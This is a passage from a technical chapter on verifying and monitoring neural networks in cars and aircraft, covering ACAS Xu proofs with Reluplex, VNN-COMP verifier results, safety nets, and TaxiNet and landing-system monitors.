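A developer may object that ordinary driving does not produce images in which 150,000 pixel values have all changed in the most damaging direction. The evidence supports this objection, since random variation of the same size had 1/388 of the effect, and even people who deliberately tried to fool commercial cars mostly failed. A safety case that claims a low average failure rate can tolerate wrong answers on inputs that almost never occur.

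The objection is sound for accidental changes of that precise kind, but not for deliberate ones. An attacker can choose a change and print it, so its frequency in ordinary traffic is irrelevant. Developers need a separate security argument for such attacks.

It is also weak against the failures of confidence described earlier, which did not depend on worst-case inputs. Rain and low light are common. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) divided real photographs of ten kinds of German road sign into dark and bright ones and tested how well recognition carried over when the brightness changed. Standard classifiers were only about 50% accurate. Training on artificially relit pictures added 10 to 20%, but this still left many errors on unaltered signs.

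An error that is rare per image can still be frequent per hour. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a fault that affects one image in a million appears about every nine hours of driving. Most such faults will be harmless, because the camera captures the same sign again a moment later. How many are harmful depends on how often errors persist throughout the car's approach to a sign and how often the system stores a sign that was never there. A developer can estimate both rates only from labelled drives in the rain, darkness and glare that the ODD includes. The network's confidence cannot replace those labels, because it can stay high in conditions where accuracy has fallen sharply.

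## ACAS Xu: proving what an aircraft collision-avoidance network will do

Nobody can list every picture of a road sign that a camera might record, so testers have to rely on samples. Proving what a network will do is more realistic when it has only a few numerical inputs and there is a written definition of the right answers. Since 2017, researchers have used networks of this kind from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, as a standard test of proof methods.

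### A two-gigabyte table and 45 small networks

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, which warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. ACAS X is a family of successors to TCAS, and ACAS Xu is the version for uncrewed aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists its seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system scores five advisories and issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right.

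The scores come from a mathematical model of encounters in which each advisory can lead to several outcomes with assumed probabilities. Engineers computed the scores for a grid of situations and stored them in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw results fill hundreds of gigabytes, that a version of the ACAS Xu table reduced about 180-fold still exceeds 2 GB, and that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

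In 2016 Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed replacing the table with neural networks. The later version that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, for a total of 13,305 adjustable constants. At four bytes per constant, all 45 networks occupy about 2.4 MB.

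These are favourable conditions for a safety argument. A network with five inputs is small enough to analyse as a whole, and the table provides correct answers to check it against, which no equivalent document does for pictures of pedestrians. But the table holds scores only at its grid points. The original system interpolates between those points, while a network computes whatever function it has learned. A network could match the table at two neighbouring points and recommend a wrong turn between them, just as the braking function described earlier failed between two tests it had passed. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out this kind of failure.

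### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

The program Reluplex checks one property at a time. A property consists of a region of inputs and a requirement on the output. Reluplex searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input whose output breaks the requirement. If it rules out every possibility, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

The search works because a ReLU is always in one of two states. It is either inactive and outputs zero, or active and passes its input on unchanged. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, can then check whether that function breaks the requirement.

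The braking function shows how this works:

f(x) = 0.8 − 8 × [ReLU(x − 30.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 30.5) + ReLU(x − 30.6)]

The requirement was an output of at least 0.5 for every distance x from 0 to 40 metres. Three ReLUs have eight combinations of states, but four of these are impossible. The third ReLU, for example, cannot be active while the first is inactive, because x would have to be both above 30.6 and below 30.4. Four cases remain:

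| Distance x (metres) | Active ReLUs | Output | Where the output is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30.4 | None | 0.8 | Nowhere |
| 30.4 to 30.5 | First | 0.8 − 8(x − 30.4) | Above 30.4375 |
| 30.5 to 30.6 | First and second | 0.8 − 8(30.6 − x) | Below 30.5625 |
| 30.6 to 40 | All three | 0.8 | Nowhere |

The second case gives a counterexample that all 41 tests at whole metres missed, such as x = 30.45, where the output is 0.4.

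Each of the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network can be active or inactive, which gives 2^300 combinations (about 2 × 10^90). Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Reluplex reduces the work by delaying the division into cases. It first uses the simplex method to assign values to each ReLU's input and output separately, even if the two do not match, and then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases only after that ReLU has needed five repairs.

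Reluplex also calculates limits on each value, which can fix a ReLU's state without dividing it into cases. If the braking question covered only distances from 0 to 30 metres, the input to the first ReLU could not exceed −0.4. All three ReLUs would be inactive, and the output would be 0.8 at every distance in that range. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that dividing about 10% of the ReLUs into cases often fixed the state of all the others.

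In one test, Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers each had up to four hours to answer each of eight simple questions about two of the networks. The best of the five answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### One property in full and the results for all ten

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks. The third concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

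- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite.
- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.
- The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

The network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, so it must advise a turn. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks they checked. They left out three networks that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute.

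| Property | Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | For an intruder approaching head-on, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
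| 4 | For a slower intruder ahead, flying the same way, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5 | For a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | For an intruder that is sufficiently far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
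| 8 | With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | For a nearby intruder after a "weak right", the advisory changes to "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | For a far-away intruder, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Property 2, one of the two violated properties, had 35 violations, but the networks' behaviour was judged acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even for a distant intruder if the aircraft was already turning, and the property was too strict to allow this. People still have to judge whether a written requirement is right, even when proof tools can check a network against it.

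Checking property 8 revealed a fault in the network. The property covers intruders behind and to the right that fly in almost the same direction, when vertical separation will be lost in 100 seconds. The counterexample consists of a distance, two angles and two speeds, all within the stated ranges. At that input, one of the three forbidden advisories ("weak right", "strong left" or "strong right") has the lowest score, and the network's advisory differs from the table's. Anyone can confirm such a result by running the network once. Simulations had already revealed a discrepancy of this kind, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

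The proofs took a lot of computation. For property 1, Reluplex took 394,517 seconds on the 41 networks it settled, an average of about 2.7 hours each.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Programs that check such properties, called verifiers, have become much faster. They compete each year in VNN-COMP, which had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets.

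Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, so the five cases that Reluplex could not settle now have answers. The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The property held in 139 of them and failed in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds on many of the problems.

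α,β-CROWN calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's values and passes them on to the next layer. If the limits on the final output are tight enough, they prove the property. Otherwise the program divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter limits for each. A graphics processor can work on many cases at once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, uses similar methods, and its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

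Results on larger networks were mixed:

| Problem set | Adjustable constants per network | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
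| VGG16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The percentages do not measure how often these networks are safe, because "settled" includes both proofs and counterexamples, and the proposers of some sets had removed the easiest problems. On the 45 traffic-sign problems, every answer from every verifier was a counterexample, so no verifier proved that the recognised sign stayed the same.

The size of a network is also a poor guide to how much a verifier can prove about it. The VGG16 network has about 10,000 times as many constants as an ACAS Xu network, but its properties cover only small changes to particular pictures, in some cases to a single pixel. ACAS Xu's Property 3 covers a whole class of physical encounters, which a person can define with limits on five numbers. Limits on pixel values cannot define "any picture of a pedestrian", so in the image problems the verifier checks whether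 the network's answer stays the same near one picture.

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues found a similar contrast between two Boeing networks in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*. The first used eight inputs to predict collisions with ground vehicles during landing, and their verifier answered each question about it in less than a second. The second classified pictures of 255 by 255 pixels. For 20 correctly classified pictures, the verifier proved that changing every pixel value by up to 0.0001 could not alter the answer, taking about 42 minutes per picture on average. With a limit of 0.001, it proved this for 6 pictures, found counterexamples for 2 and ran out of time on 12. Today's verifiers are faster, but it is still much harder to verify networks that process camera images than networks that take a few measurements.

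### Inputs that no property covers

A proof applies only to the inputs its property specifies. The limits in property 7 roughly indicate the networks' full input space: distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of this space by volume. Five of the ten properties apply to the network used when there is no previous turn and no remaining vertical separation, and together they cover about 0.07% of its inputs.

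The part of the input space with a head-on intruder at close range matters more than most of the rest, regardless of its volume. Some properties are also weak where they apply. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" but permits a turn in either direction, even towards the intruder. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give dangerous advice in a situation none of them describes.

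New properties can reveal new failures in networks that researchers have studied for years. VNN-COMP 2026 added a set of 50 problems called "monotonic ACAS Xu", and four verifiers found a counterexample to every one. The name suggests the problems test whether a score moves in only one direction as an input increases. The organisers had not yet received a description of the set, so it is unclear whether any of the 50 failures would endanger an aircraft.

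Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes in the inputs could alter the advisory at five chosen points. At one point, they found that a change of 0.05 could alter it and proved that a change of 0.025 could not. Such proofs cover only the neighbourhood of each point, not the inputs between neighbourhoods.

### From a correct advisory to a safe encounter

Property 3 applies only when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. At that speed they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 3 degrees per second, so even if the turn begins instantly, it moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways before they meet. If the two are at the same height, they may still collide even though the network satisfies the property, because an advisory that could prevent the collision would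 have to come much earlier.

A proof about safety therefore has to follow an encounter over time. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path, and the new position becomes part of the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. A typical closed-loop proof works as follows:

1. The engineer divides all possible positions and headings into small cells.
2. A verifier lists every advisory that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
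3. A model of aircraft motion gives all the cells that the aircraft could reach in the next time step after each of those advisories.
4. The program repeats the process for the new cells. If no sequence of steps leads from the permitted starting cells to a collision, the system is safe under the model's assumptions.

Julian and Kochenderfer published work of this kind in 2019. According to Christensen and colleagues, the two proved collision-avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS issues horizontal turn advisories, and VCAS advises pilots to climb or descend. These proofs are much more direct evidence of safety than the ten properties, because they concern the outcome of an encounter.

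The result depends on the model of motion as well as on the network. If the model limits how fast intruders can turn, the proof does not cover one that turns faster. HCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards for ACAS Xu cover speeds from 0 to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. The proof can fail even when the system is safe, because the program must allow for an aircraft being anywhere in a cell and so may find a path to a collision that no real aircraft could follow.

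Closed-loop proofs are also harder to compute. Kouvaros and colleagues note that many questions about behaviour over unlimited time are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them correctly in every case. Verifiers therefore usually check a limited number of steps. This restricts the proof less for an aircraft encounter that lasts a minute or two than for a car that drives all day.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

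Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network.

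The difference matters when two advisories have almost equal scores. A proof may show that "strong right" always scores lower than "clear of conflict", but if the scores differ by less than the rounding error, the computer may select "clear of conflict".

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors can invalidate verification results. For a trained network checked by a complete verifier, one designed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, their method efficiently found inputs that contradicted the verifier's claims of robustness. They also designed networks that caused another type of verifier to give wrong results. A property reported as proved for all inputs can therefore be false for the network as the computer runs it. Because Jia and Rinard searched deliberately for these failures,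 their work does not show how often rounding would change an advisory in flight.

Reluplex has this weakness too. Exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of a certain type and recalculated the equations if it exceeded 0.000001. They say these precautions increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them.

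Engineers can close much of this gap by proving a property with a margin. If a proof shows that the right advisory leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can change each score by no more than 0.0001, rounding cannot reverse the order. This argument requires a reliable limit on the rounding error for the actual hardware and software. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers model floating-point arithmetic exactly or allow for the largest errors it could cause. PyRAT, one of the three verifiers that settled all the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

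The VNN-COMP organisers cannot always determine whether a counterexample is genuine. They run each one through the network using a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the threshold for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its points, but the organisers do not let the counterexample overrule another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could be classified differently on another computer.

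Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 produced at least one result that the organisers judged wrong or unsupported. The worst had 955 such results, mainly because of a late bug in the code that reported counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from verifiers. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claim that none exists depends on the verifier's own calculations. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

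### Safety nets: storing the network's mistakes

With a safety net, engineers don't have to prove that a network is right everywhere. They compare the network with the original table and, wherever the two disagree, store the table's answer as an exception. In flight, the system uses the stored answer if the current situation is one of these exceptions, and the network's answer otherwise. A less accurate network needs more exceptions, but the combined system still gives the same answers as the table.

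Damour and colleagues introduced the design for ACAS Xu in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the design divided the input space into boxes with edges at the table's grid values. For each box, verifiers tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. For any box that lacked a proof, the system stored the table's entries. The guarantee therefore covered the space between grid points as well as the points themselves. The study was limited to aircraft with no remaining vertical separation and fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second, but it still required 304,000 boxes. The two best network designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases.

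Christensen and colleagues examined how the choice of network affects the size of a safety net. They used HCAS and VCAS and replaced the proofs with a simpler check that runs each network at every grid point. They varied the number and width of layers, the activation function and the form of the output, and trained each combination five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units generally needed the fewest exceptions. Training a network to choose the best advisory worked much better than training it to reproduce all the scores.

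The final systems had these sizes, where 1 MiB is about 1.05 million bytes. The last row is a calculation from the number of grid points:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network was right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
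| Size of a plain table with one byte per point | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The networks had been trained on every grid point. Testing them on the same points was reasonable because the aim was to compress a known table, though it would normally be a serious mistake. The errors show that a network can give a wrong answer even for an input it was trained on. Christensen and colleagues suggest that some of the HCAS errors arise because −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's numerical scale.

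They report that the safety nets are almost a thousand times smaller than a table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. Both comparisons use a table of at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, a much larger system than HCAS or VCAS. A safety net returns only the advisory for the nearest grid point, and a plain table could do the same with one byte per point. Both safety nets are larger than such a table. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain table but more than half its size. For HCAS, the networks alone take up 3.22 MiB, so storing the exceptions more compactly would not make the safety net smaller than the plain table.

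The method could save more memory in a full-sized system, but the study did not build one. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If the full system also had 40 networks and they were wrong at 0.35% of the points, it would need about 168 million exceptions. These would take up 3.5 GB at 21 bytes each, which is enough for five inputs and an advisory. That is far less than the 48 GB needed for a plain table with one byte per point, but still about seven times the flight computer's 512 MB of memory. A real system could have a higher or lower error rate, and better compression would reduce the memory needed. Christensen and colleagues describe their own sizes as a demonstration of the method rather than an estimate for certified equipment.

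Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, even though an aircraft computer would be slower than the workstation used for timing. On the workstation's processor, an HCAS advisory took about 20 microseconds and a VCAS advisory about 46 microseconds, while ACAS X updates its advice once a second.

The guarantee of correct answers applies only at the grid points, and in flight the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest one. The HCAS grid has steps of 9 degrees for angles and 8,000 feet for the longest distances, so an intruder 44,000 feet away can be 4,000 feet from the nearest grid distance. The system then returns the table's answer for a somewhat different encounter. The original ACAS X avoids this by interpolating between grid points, and the 2021 design avoided it by checking whole boxes. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

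Their design could simplify approval, because a complete comparison with the table would satisfy several of the European aviation regulator's proposed objectives for learned components. But the safety net will also reproduce any fault in the table, including any bad advice that results if the model behind the scores misjudges how intruders behave.

The approach requires a finite list of inputs and a known right answer for each. A network that locates a runway in a camera image meets neither requirement, because there are far too many possible images to list and no table gives the runway's position in each one.

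## Vision-based taxiing and landing: monitors that must notice unfamiliar images

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to help aircraft steer along runways and taxiways. It uses pictures from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline in degrees. A controller written by engineers turns these estimates into steering commands. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version of TaxiNet with 24 layers.

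Boeing's main requirement is that the whole system keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A matching requirement for the network would have to give the correct estimate for every picture, and nobody can write that in terms of pixels. The correct estimate depends on the aircraft's position, and the same position produces different pictures at noon, in rain and in late afternoon. Researchers reduced the pictures to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that a verifier could analyse a simplified network, but this doesn't solve the problem, because with 256 brightness levels per pixel there are still about 10^308 possible pictures.

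### Shadows, early mornings and a crossing runway

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for conditions in which TaxiNet fails. They connected it to a flight simulator and varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the rainfall and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 metres of it in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The Boeing members of the team did not tell the others which images they had used for training.

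In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. It consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear from view.

Failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the pictures were bright and sharp and a person describing the ODD would probably list these conditions among the easiest. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The large swings in performance disappeared when they repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator. They also reran the failed cases with the true values in place of the network's estimates, and the controller met the requirement every time, so the network's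 errors had caused all the failures.

Retraining on new pictures from the simulator helped:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

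The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it usually strayed several metres from the centreline. It also did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. All versions had training sets of the same size, so extra pictures of the crossing meant fewer of everything else. Fremont and colleagues stress that TaxiNet is a prototype and that a 14% failure rate is far too high for a safety-critical system.

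*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, shows the effect of lighting even more clearly. It covers five small networks that do the same job as TaxiNet using the 8 by 16 pictures. Four networks learned from one lighting condition each, and the fifth learned from all four. The table gives their losses, which combine squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

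| Training pictures | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The morning network's loss roughly doubles at most in the afternoon and under cloud, but it rises 45-fold at night. A developer who tested only the first two conditions could not have predicted that rise from the results. The network trained on night pictures still had a high loss at night, which suggests that part of the error is aleatoric, because a dark picture of 128 pixels may contain too little information to locate the centreline.

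Gaps can also come from how developers collect pictures. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann examined a training set from aircraft that had started at one end of a runway and taxied along it normally. The set had no pictures of an aircraft entering the runway halfway along, although a real aircraft may well do so.

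### Run-time assurance: measuring the position another way

Engineers can limit the harm from such errors without improving the network. In a design called run-time assurance, conventional software monitors the system during operation and switches to a simpler fallback when the network can no longer be trusted. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting the network's authority rather than making the network verifiable.

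Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied this design to a taxiing network, using a Boeing test platform according to Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The system has four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Calculates cross-track error by adding up velocity measurements | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
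| Inertial | Calculates cross-track error by adding up acceleration measurements | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the network's input resembles its training data | To allow recovery after the system has slowed or stopped the aircraft |

One component selects the most reliable position estimate, and another issues the command NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The command depends on the aircraft's current position and on where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and is pointing 3 degrees away from the centreline. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 1.3 metres sideways while braking. At half the speed, it needs 6.25 metres and drifts 0.3 metres. SLOW therefore gives the network time to improve its estimate without the aircraft stopping and blocking the runway.

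For the demonstration, Cofer deliberately used a badly trained network, one trained only on morning pictures, and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They did the same when a network trained only on afternoon pictures ran at noon. These individual runs show that the design can work, but not how often it would fail.

The system used a separate measurement of the aircraft's position to decide when to stop it, so it did not have to recognise the afternoon pictures as unfamiliar. It used the comparison with the training data only for recovery. This is a strong design where such a measurement exists. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) adds that a monitor needs a specification that engineers can implement correctly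 and a higher level of assurance than the function it monitors.

The backup monitors also have limits. Conventional edge detection needs visible markings, so it would probably fail at the same runway crossing as TaxiNet. Inertial estimates drift because small errors in acceleration add up. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put the position estimate off by 1.5 metres, the most Boeing allows, in about 17 seconds.

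Switching between components can also create hazards. He and Schumann require a switch that avoids sudden jolts and does not switch back and forth repeatedly. Their switch can also change to another neural network that works better in the current conditions before resorting to the fallback.

Boeing has continued to work on automatic taxiing. In 2025 it tested a system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, with pilots on board. Boeing (2025) says that pilots would constantly monitor such a system, as they do with an autopilot.

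### Why landing is harder to monitor

A taxiing aircraft can stop when its monitors disagree with the network. An aircraft on approach has to keep flying, so it must switch to another landing aid or climb away and try again. After touchdown, it may not have time to do either. Paul and colleagues considered a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway at this stage, using three cameras with a network and an input filter for each. They classify both misleading data from the combined system and the loss of data from all three units as catastrophic. If the filters reject every image, they therefore replace one catastrophic failure with another. Having three cameras offers little protection against darkness or fog, which affects all of them at once.

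*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of a typical vision-based landing system. A detector draws a box around the runway, a second network finds features inside the box, such as the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation works out the aircraft's position from them. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later stages may fail.

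A vision-based landing system must locate the runway very accurately, even though the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in a picture taken several kilometres away. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that an error of more than two pixels in the positions of the runway's corners can shift the aircraft's calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the approach path.

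### Checking the operating domain, the picture and the output

Dario and colleagues divide monitors for learned components into three categories. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, usually with other sensors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the image differs from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the network's internal values or output.

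For landing, the operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside a cone of permitted approaches. The cone extends from about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres from the runway, with limits on the aircraft's direction and tilt. Engineers can write these limits as ordinary rules and verify them. The written ODD also requires clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor cannot check these conditions because the dataset has no weather records.

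Their OOD monitor uses four properties of a picture: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It works as follows, with invented figures for brightness:

1. Before deployment, engineers calculate the average brightness of every training picture, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. They fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to these values.
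3. They choose cut-offs that leave 1% of the curve at each end, for example 0.31 and 0.68.
4. They repeat the process for the other three properties.
5. In flight, the monitor calculates all four values for each new picture and rejects it if any value is outside its range. A picture with a brightness of 0.74 is rejected, even if the other three values are normal.

The score is fast and easy to explain, but it ignores where things are in the picture. If a truck on the runway fills a thousandth of the picture, it can change the average brightness by at most 0.001, so the monitor would almost certainly accept the picture.

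Another approach is to check whether the network's answers are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. The network estimates the position of each runway corner and the likely error of each estimate. A program then finds the aircraft position that best fits all the corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and measures the mismatch with the network's estimates. It rejects the output if the mismatch is too large compared with the predicted errors.

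They added this check because a network's estimates of its own errors, like a classifier's confidence, are reliable only on the kinds of images it handles well. The check can expose some errors on other images because it also uses the runway's known shape, which does not depend on the network.

The check cannot detect some errors. Four corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns, so only two independent combinations of errors can produce a mismatch. If the network marks the corners of an identical parallel runway, all four are wrong but consistent with each other, so the check misses the mistake. This matters in practice because airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the pictures in LARDv2, a dataset for landing research.

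### The April 2026 comparison of landing monitors

Dario and colleagues tested the three categories of monitor on the same runway detector, a small network, YOLOv5-n. They used LARD, the predecessor of LARDv2. LARD's training set has 12,212 synthetic pictures made with Google Earth Studio, but only 64% of these were inside the permitted approach cone. They trained on 6,410 of the permitted pictures, from 22 runways, and validated on another 1,458, from five other runways.

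The test set had 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 new runways. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the pictures.

The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in training and grouped similar ones together. It then defined a box for each group, with a lower and upper limit for every value. In operation, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

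The table shows percentages of all test pictures, except for the last column, which is a calculation from the others.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
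| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The monitors lowered the error rate only from 20.2% among all pictures to 17.7% among those they accepted, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not reduce it further. Dario and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the categories complement each other.

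Better monitors may still be possible. Dario and colleagues chose a simple OOD score to illustrate the principle and treated each picture separately, whereas a real system could compare successive pictures. They acknowledge that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system.

The OOD monitor has cut-offs of 1% at each end for four properties, so it should reject at most about 8% of pictures like those in training. Its actual rejection rate of 19.1% suggests that pictures of new runways differ from the training pictures in these properties, even without bad weather. Training on 22 runways may be too narrow a basis for deciding what is normal.

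### Unusual pictures and wrong answers

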